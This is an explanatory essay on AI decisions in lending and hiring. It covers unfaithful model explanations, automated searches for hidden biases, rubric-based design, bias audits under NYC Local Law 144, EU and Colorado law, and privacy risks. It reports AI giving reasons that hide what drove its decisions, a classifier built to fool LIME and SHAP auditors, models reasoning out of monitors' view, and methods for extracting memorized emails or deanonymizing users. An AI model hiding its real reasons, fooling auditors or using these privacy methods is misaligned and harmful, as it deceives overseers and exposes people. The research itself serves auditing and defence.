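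If the bank uses a language model, the model can also write reasons before or with its decision, for instance that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. It generates these reasons word by word, like any other text, and nothing in the process checks them against what drove the decision. Language models are also poor at describing the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which the changes that models proposed were either larger than necessary or too small to reverse it.

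The bank could instead build a system that decides through readable criteria. A model might grade her repayment history 2 out of 5, her spare income 1 and her job stability 4. A fixed formula then weights the grades:

3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 14

If the pass mark is 20, she is refused, and the sum shows exactly why. The formula can't use a factor it doesn't include, although prejudice could still affect the grades.

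### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds reasonable and faithful if it reflects what actually drove the decision. Suppose a model rejects a loan application from a woman who mentions volunteering at her church, and explains that her debts are too high. That explanation is plausible. But suppose the model also approves an application that is identical except that it mentions a Hindu temple instead of a church. If the reasoning for both decisions discusses only debt, it omits the only difference between the applications.

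The usual test of faithfulness therefore builds on the paired-input test. The tester changes one detail, looks for decisions that flip, and then checks whether the explanation mentions that detail. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes faithfulness tests that rely on a single run, because a decision can flip by chance.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested several kinds of explanation that models gave for their own answers, including lists of the most important words. Faithfulness varied so much between models and datasets that a good result on one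 task was no reason to trust explanations on another.

Attribution methods can also mislead. LIME and SHAP both query a model with artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that could tell artificial inputs from real cases. It used race to decide the real cases and a harmless feature to decide the artificial ones, so the explanations often pointed to the harmless feature. The classifier was designed to deceive, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way. But an auditor can't rely on a LIME or SHAP chart alone to clear a lender that might want to cheat.

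Written reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways, and no single test catches them all. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match each problem to a test:

| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a justification for it | Change a detail that affects the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
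| The model needs to write at length to reach its answer, but the words don't show how it does so | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether the answers get worse |

For the refused applicant, the main concern is a justification written to fit the answer.

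### An automated search for unstated influences

A tester who changes one detail has to guess which detail matters. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, automates the guessing. It looks for unverbalized biases, factors that shift a model's decisions although its stated reasoning does not cite them. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). For each task, the search works as follows:

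1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes attributes that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
2. Another model edits each application into two versions, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A third model checks the edits, and the search drops attributes whose edits change something else as well.
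3. The tested model decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites an attribute as a factor in more than 30% of them, the search drops that attribute.
4. The tested model decides on both versions of 200 applications. The search drops any attribute that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.
5. McNemar's test, the test for paired decisions, shows whether the flips lean in one direction. The search then repeats steps 4 and 5 with more applications, and stops early if the evidence is already very strong or an attribute has almost no chance of reaching significance.

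Because it tests so many attributes, the search applies the Bonferroni correction to those that remain after step 3. For Claude on loans, 84 of 152 remained, which lowers the usual 5% threshold to

0.05 / 84 = 0.0006

The check in step 2 was strict and removed 42% of the proposed attributes. These are the results for all seven models together:

| Task | Applications | Attributes entering step 3 | Unstated influences found |
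|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 90 | 23 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 152 | 18 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 79 | 11 |

The 52 findings include repeats, since the search tested gender in several ways and counted each separately. Most concern gender or ethnicity, influences that earlier researchers had suspected. The search also found influences that nobody had told it to look for. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application was in formal language, and both, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash, approved more when the English was flawless. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it.

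A model's explanation can omit something that influenced its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 favored loan applicants with a minority religion by 3.7 points, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, Claude rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

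In another pair of applications, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 applied for a motorcycle loan. When the application called him Caucasian, Claude found the income suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused. When it called him African American, Claude described the income as strong and approved the loan. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who saw only one of them. Across 1,490 applications, minority applicants had a 6-point advantage, and Claude cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's stated ethnicity.

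### How far to trust the search

Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by secretly instructing a Gemma model to favour or penalize certain applicants and to hide that it was doing so. The method found 34 of the 40 biases and correctly identified the direction of each. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the method correctly dropped all 40 cases.

Some of the reported uncertainty is overstated. All 52 findings passed the significance test, yet a third of their 95% confidence intervals include zero. The formula for these intervals is meant for two separate groups of applicants, so it ignores that each application appears in both versions. For Claude and religion, the published interval is 0.4 to 7.0 points, while the reported p-value implies a paired interval of about 2.2 to 5.2 points.

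A bigger weakness is the rule for what counts as citing an attribute. A model that dismisses an attribute as "not a factor" counts as citing it, so the search would drop the attribute even if it changed the decision. This matters most for Grok, which often brought up race or gender and, in loan decisions, called such details irrelevant. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The search found no unstated influences for Grok in university admissions, but its decisions there may still have been biased.

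An influence that the search finds may still be fair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave the user to judge whether the shift is legitimate. Good English might be a fair criterion for a job that involves writing reports, but it has little to do with repaying a loan and could stand in for national origin. The Spanish result is similarly unclear. In a follow-up with four other models, adding fluent Spanish to a résumé raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 percentage points, while French and German made little difference. This suggests the models responded to ethnicity as well as language skills, but each comparison used only 200 résumés.

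### What stated reasoning still reveals

The same search is also evidence that stated reasoning can reveal what influences a model's decisions. It covered 2,247 combinations of model and attribute, and dropped about four-fifths of them because the model cited the attribute. Not all of those attributes necessarily affected decisions, but some had large effects. In one follow-up hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than any unstated influence. The model cited it in 79% of its responses, so an employer who read the reasoning would have noticed.

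Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that the usual tests concentrate on failures and overlook how much explanations reveal. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's next decision. A model first answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

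gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, the gain is 28% of the possible improvement (0.07 / 0.25). Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. A model's explanation of its own decision therefore seems to contain some information that an outsider could not supply.

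Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models predicted the next decision incorrectly after reading them. In one ethical dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men. However, gender was not a common cause of such failures. In predictions of people's income, changing the person's education made misleading explanations more likely, but changing their sex or race did not.

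These results are compatible with the hidden influences in the loan experiment. A factor that shifts approvals by 3.7 points changes few decisions, so explanations could always omit it and still predict the model's behaviour well. Such explanations would satisfy a bank that wants to know roughly how its system works, but would not help the applicants whose outcomes changed because of their religion.

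### Faithfulness in newer models

Estimates of faithfulness depend heavily on the test. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models mentioned using a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases, and a later study of 12 open-weight models whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The ranges come from different experiments, so they don't show that faithfulness improved. In the later study, a model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer, so longer explanations are no more trustworthy.

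The paper on reasoning rigidity also cites an experiment in which rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without affecting accuracy. Such training does not reward a model for describing how it reached the answer. The loan experiment also included a model trained to reason with rewards for correct answers, QwQ-32B, which had as many unstated influences as a related model without that training.

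Developers' own reports on 2026 models are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. It was also much better at controlling the content of its reasoning when instructed to. Google found no such increase in control for Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it audits its models, but less in the more powerful ones. However, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

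Most of these tests are meant to show whether a monitor could catch a model misbehaving, so they provide little direct evidence about prejudice in loan decisions. But if a model can decide without writing down its reasons, an applicant or auditor has less to read. The three companies are also hard to compare, because each uses its own tests and none reports a full set covering all the ways reasoning can be unfaithful.

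### Deciding through a rubric

A lender or university can avoid relying on a model's explanation of its decisions by building the criteria into how those decisions are made. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tests this approach on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. To imitate prejudiced officers, the researchers raised the men's scores by an average of b points and lowered the women's by the same amount. They then trained models to predict the altered scores.

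The ordinary approach turns each application into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text but has no readable meaning. Isley and colleagues left gender out of the data, but a simple model could still identify it from the embeddings almost perfectly. To measure the resulting bias, they made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and other clues. The expected gap between the predictions for the two versions is

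gap = baseline gap + 2b × D

where D is how much more likely the male version looks to have come from a man, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this data D was 0.91, so the model would pass on nearly all the prejudice in the scores. The baseline was −0.64, a slight advantage for women. If officers favoured men by b = 1, the gap would be

−0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91 = 1.18 points

in favour of men. The baseline gap may exist because the embeddings miss qualities that matter for admission and are more common among women, which leaves gender as a stand-in for them. So a model can treat men and women differently even when the scores it learned from were fair.

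The alternative replaces the embedding with a rubric. Experts define hundreds of criteria, such as relevant coursework, grades, work experience and the strength of recommendation letters. A language model scores each application on every criterion, and the admissions model receives only those scores. A rubric that contains little information about gender keeps D small, so little of the prejudice affects the model's decisions. Isley and colleagues report that using the rubric reduced the gaps between groups and selected better students, as judged by the officers' original scores.

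An auditor can check such a system directly by swapping the gender clues in an application and seeing which criteria scores change. The weights show how much each change affects the result. If a recommendation letter gets a higher score when it says "he", the university can correct or remove that criterion. If the system gave only a single written explanation, the auditor would have to guess where the bias entered.

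The rubric leaves some problems unsolved. Unstated factors can also influence the language model that scores the letters, although a score for one letter is easier to check than a decision about a whole person. A criterion such as uninterrupted employment can act as a proxy for sex. A rejected applicant would not learn much from a list of several hundred scores, so someone would still have to choose which to report. The experiment covered one programme and used simple, artificial prejudice that real officers may not share.

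### Translating activations into text

Another way around unreliable explanations is to examine the activations, the numbers a model computes while it works. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to translate them. One copy turns an activation h into a written description. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, giving ĥ. Training reduces the average error

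L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild. The researchers measure quality as the share of variation in the original activations that the rebuilt ones capture. The score would be 0 if the second copy always guessed the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilt every activation perfectly. Their translators scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal things that a model has inferred but not written, such as a user's gender or occupation. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a loan decision, such a tool might show that the model had registered the applicant's religion. That alone would not prove that religion affected the outcome, since a model can register a detail without using it.

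A researcher can test for an effect by editing the description, turning it back into an activation and seeing whether the model's output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. The activations suggested that Claude was planning to end a line with "rabbit", so they changed the description to be about a mouse. Claude then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, although some of the altered lines were garbled. The switch is evidence that the description had captured a real plan.

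The translations can also be false, because training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. For a text about a dynasty, a translator might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and confirm them by other methods.

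Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also need access to the model's activations, which a bank that rents a model over the internet doesn't have. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers could try them, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and translators for several open models.

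## Disclosure, audits and human review

Even if a bank cannot trust a model's explanation of its own decision, it can publish what it knows about the model, have an auditor check the results, tell applicants how it decided, and let an employee overrule the outcome. Some laws now require such steps. Each step relies on a different party and catches a different kind of problem.

| Duty | Who must act | What it can catch | What it usually misses |
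|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model | The developer | Known weaknesses, and uses that nobody tested | Bias that arises only in a customer's own use |
| Audit the results | The employer or lender, with an independent auditor | Gaps between groups across many decisions | A mistake about one person |
| Tell the affected person | The organization that decides | Wrong facts in that person's file | Patterns, because each person sees one decision |
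| Let a human overrule the system | A trained employee | A decision that the evidence in the file contradicts | A small bias that looks reasonable in every single file |

### What developers report about bias

Developers document their models mainly in system cards, which are published reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The bias and integrity section of a 2026 Anthropic card has three parts, on political even-handedness, the question-answering benchmark BBQ, and election integrity. Among the reports that Vladimirova and colleagues examined, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 also includes BBQ, DeepSeek's report on its third model hardly discusses bias, and Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro emphasizes safety and review processes.

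A buyer can therefore compare Anthropic and OpenAI on BBQ, but a high BBQ score is now weak evidence about bias elsewhere. None of the three parts of Anthropic's section covers hiring or lending, so an employer could not learn from it whether the model rates résumés fairly.

The cards also go out of date quickly. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek's third model all have successors. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on its standard safety tests, which include bias and integrity. By 9 November it had released the next version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A customer that switched to it that day needed a new card for the same reason it needed a new audit.

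Developers are disclosing less overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores them out of 100 on what they reveal about their leading models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use the models after release. Training data matters most for detecting bias, since outsiders who can't see it have trouble tracing a bias to its source.

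Part of the fall in scores may come from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria, and that it added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, which the new criteria alone seem unlikely to explain. Stanford University (2025) reports that the 13 companies fell into three clusters, at about 75, 35 and 15 points, with IBM scoring highest. Companies in the same market made very different choices about disclosure, so doing business does not in itself require secrecy.

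The index is also dated, because it scored OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which are all now several generations old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that wrote their own transparency reports. The researchers had to prepare the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. A high score means only that a company disclosed a lot, so a company could disclose serious bias in full and still score well.

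### Political neutrality as a test of bias

The political section of Anthropic's card reports on political bias, which discrimination law mostly does not cover. This bias has become commercially important in the United States because of Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy and sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

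In December 2025 the White House budget office followed with memorandum M-26-04, which tells agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Agencies must also ask vendors for documentation, such as a system card and an acceptable-use policy, and a way for users to report bad answers. The policy therefore relies more on disclosure than on a minimum test score.

Discrimination law covers how people fare, including whether an employer treated someone worse because of race or sex, or used a method that shuts out one group without good reason. The order covers the content of a model's answers. A model could discuss every political dispute evenly and still reject women more often than men with the same résumé. It could also deny no one a job but breach neutrality by telling every user that affirmative action is right.

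Gemini's historical images are a good example for supporters of the order, which itself cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers. A government that relies on a chatbot for facts has an interest in avoiding such errors. Supporters can also cite the hiring studies in which aligned models favoured women and Black candidates, which suggest that training against one bias can produce another.

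The main objection to the order is that it is not neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, and includes in it concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many social scientists treat as subjects for research. A developer that wants federal contracts might drop useful fairness training because an official could call it ideological. The exception for judgments that users can see reduces this risk, because a developer could publish the target mix of its image generator, but it is unclear how much disclosure would be enough.

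Political neutrality is at least partly measurable. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. It uses a political version of the paired-input test. A model gets two requests from opposite sides of a topic, such as one to argue for a policy and one to argue against it, and another model judges whether the two answers are equally good. Scores for the six models tested ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

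This measure can conflict with the order's other principle. If one side of a dispute relies on a false claim, a truthful model will write a weaker case for that side, or add a correction, and lose points for even-handedness. Anthropic also designed the test and uses it on its own products, so agencies would have better evidence if someone else ran it.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws to require bias audits, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

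The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the most selected group, as set out in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. Dividing each group's rate of advancing by the higher rate gives a ratio of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women. US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

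The impact ratio measures demographic parity, so a ratio of 1 doesn't show that the tool judges each group equally well. A low ratio may reflect a real difference in qualifications between the applicants from each group. A paired-input test would help show whether the tool itself treats groups differently, but the law doesn't require one.

For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. An employer may use a very different cutoff. If a company interviews only the top 5%, a group could have a ratio of 1 at the median and still be almost absent from the interviews.

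Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, never by sex alone. An earlier study of 13 audit reports had found 96% of the ratios above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

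Missing data makes even these figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation left those people out. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all x unknown applicants belonged to one group. If that group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, its true selection rate must lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

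Suppose the sex of 20 more applicants in the example is unknown. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120 = 0.33 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 60 / 120 = 0.5 and the ratio 1. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either a clear disadvantage for women or no disadvantage.

Calculated this way, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

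Some audits contain hardly any information about the employer that published them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several companies, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. One audit used scores from a random-number function, which can't reveal anything about a hiring tool. Another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

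Few employers publish an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The rest may still be complying with the law. Applicant-tracking software doesn't necessarily score applicants, and the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that gives the software's score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight seems to fall outside the law's scope.

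New York City has done little to find out which employers are complying with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

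Even so, without the law companies would not have published the documents on which all this criticism depends, and most of the law's faults can be fixed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format and coverage of more protected groups, among other changes. An archive would also stop employers from overwriting last year's results with this year's at the same web address, which the researchers saw repeatedly.

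### Rights to notice, explanation and review

An audit does not help an applicant who has just been refused. Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorized by law. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

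The word "solely" seems to leave a large gap, because a company could have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an understandable account of how the company used their data. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which says how different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

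The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Developers have to document these systems, look for bias in the data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were to take effect in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

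Systems already on the market when the duties begin, such as hiring tools, are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision made using a high-risk system seriously affects them. They can ask the organization that used the system for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The 2026 regulation did not change this article, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the right will probably have little practical use before December 2027. Until then, rejected applicants in Europe mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

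Colorado has also weakened its AI law. In 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States, which would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, before that law took effect, the governor signed a replacement that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Ordinary discrimination law still applies. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

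The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services. For the refused loan applicant, it works like this:

1. Before the decision, the bank has to give notice that it uses such software. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of refusing her, it must describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it.
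3. If she asks, it must give further details, such as the software's name, version and developer, and the kinds of personal data it used.
4. She can correct wrong facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores.
5. She can ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must have the authority and training to change the decision. Under the act, the reviewer must also consider the primary evidence, must not default to the software's output, and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. The applicant has no equally explicit right to learn those factors. She might learn that software scored her application but not that her debts lowered the score, unless the state's detailed rules or federal credit law require that disclosure.

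The act deals better with models that change. Developers must tell customers about updates likely to affect the results, and both must keep records for three years. These records can include version numbers, which would help an auditor identify which model produced a disputed decision. Developers must also document intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of training data, but the act does not specifically require them to include the results of bias tests.

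Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so a refused applicant can't sue under the act. Businesses and consumer groups both dislike the draft rules of October 2026, for opposite reasons. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding. EPIC, a privacy organization, and two other consumer groups called for stronger rules.

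### Do human reviewers correct bias?

Colorado's act, the GDPR and the AI Act all rely partly on a person who can overrule the software. Experiments suggest that such people often carry the software's bias into their decisions.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how biased AI recommendations affect people's hiring decisions. They asked 528 people to choose whom to interview for 16 occupations from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The recommendations came from a simulated AI system whose bias the researchers controlled. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. This happened whichever group the recommendations favoured, so participants were not just acting on their own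 prejudice.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that experienced recruiters may not do better than these participants, who were recruited online and had no real job to fill. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Fair advice led to less gender bias in the final decisions, so improving the system helped more in these experiments than adding human oversight. The professionals' own biases still had some effect.

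A smaller gap after review doesn't prove that the reviewers noticed the bias. Suppose a system recommends 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, and reviewers follow it 90% of the time and reverse it at random otherwise. They accept

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of men

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42% of women

The gap falls from 20 points to 16, even though the reviewers never looked at any files. To find out whether review works, an employer would have to check whether the decisions reviewers overruled were wrong.

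Explanations may not help reviewers do this. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), people had to work out someone's occupation from a short biography. They saw an AI suggestion and an explanation that highlighted the words behind it. The explanations did not help them tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. When the highlighted words were obviously about gender, people overruled more of the suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, people trusted the system more, including when it made stereotyped mistakes.

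An explanation helped reviewers correct bias when it made the bias obvious, but otherwise tended to make them trust the output. A bank's reviewer is more likely to see an explanation that doesn't reveal the bias, as with the janitor's loan application, where Claude's stated reasons gave no hint of race.

Changes to the review itself may help. In the University of Washington experiment, people who first took a test of their implicit associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. This gain is modest, comes from one experiment, and may fade once the test becomes routine. An employer could also add deliberately biased recommendations to the reviewers' work and count how many they catch. This would show whether reviewers avoid defaulting to the software, as Colorado's act requires.

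## Privacy: what the remedies protect and what they put at risk

An auditor who compares how a lender treats religious groups has to know the applicants' religions, and a bank that explains a refusal may reveal something about the records behind the decision. Fairness and openness can therefore reduce privacy. They also do little to protect it, because most privacy harms from generative models don't depend on unequal treatment. A model can reproduce personal data that it memorized in training, it can infer private traits from ordinary text, and the system around it can leak what users type.

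### Memorized personal data

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested whether the open Pythia models would reproduce 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify a device on the internet) from a public training collection. Each model was given the text that came just before each detail. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, continued with the exact detail in 13.6% of cases, and the smallest in 2.7%. The largest model's rate was about 20% for email addresses and 3% to 5% for phone numbers.

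Someone can extract such data from a model without having the original document. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent the model GPT-J 5,000 prompts that contained only a blank email header. On average, the replies included 374 different addresses from the emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company whose correspondence was in the training data. The researchers counted only addresses found in that data, because a model asked for an address will almost always write something that looks like one.

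A correct answer can still be a guess. Suppose a web page gives an office's fax number as 555-010-4421, and its phone number is 555-010-4422. A model that copies the fax number and changes the last digit gets the phone number right without having memorized it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure how much the prompt gives away:

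overlap = length of the longest run shared with the prompt / length of the personal detail

In this example, the overlap is 9/10, or 0.9. Luo and colleagues tested models trained on public web text in 32 languages. The largest reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the rest. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When they counted only cases with low overlap, the success rate fell almost to zero.

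The Pythia figure for email addresses is probably too high, because a model can often guess an address from the person's name. Guessing is a much weaker explanation for the Enron addresses, because a blank header contains no names. All these models are old or small, because researchers can verify memorization only when the training data is public. Their rates are therefore weak evidence about today's leading models.

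Bias tests could show whether such leaks affect some groups more than others, but would not stop the leaks. Fairness training changes how a model treats groups but does not remove a phone number the model has memorized. Explaining an output cannot keep the number private because the output has already revealed it.

### Traits inferred from ordinary text

Even a model that had memorized nothing could work out a lot about a person from what they write. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had nine models read comments from 520 Reddit profiles and guess traits such as location, income and sex. The best model was about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses. When one person complained about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", GPT-4 recognized the manoeuvre as one associated with Melbourne. The models cost about 1/100 as much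 as human readers and took about 1/240 of the time. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) later found that models also beat people at inferring traits from combinations of posts and images.

Software that removes names and addresses from a text offers limited protection. Staab and colleagues found that models could still infer many of the writers' traits from local slang and other clues in anonymized comments. *Beyond PII* (2025) gives the example of a landmark that reveals a city the writer never named.

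A language model can identify an anonymous writer if the text contains enough clues. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities. After names, links and other direct identifiers were removed from the profiles, AI agents with web access correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. People who openly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. But the search cost only $1 to $4 per profile, so work that once took an investigator hours is now cheap enough to run on thousands of people.

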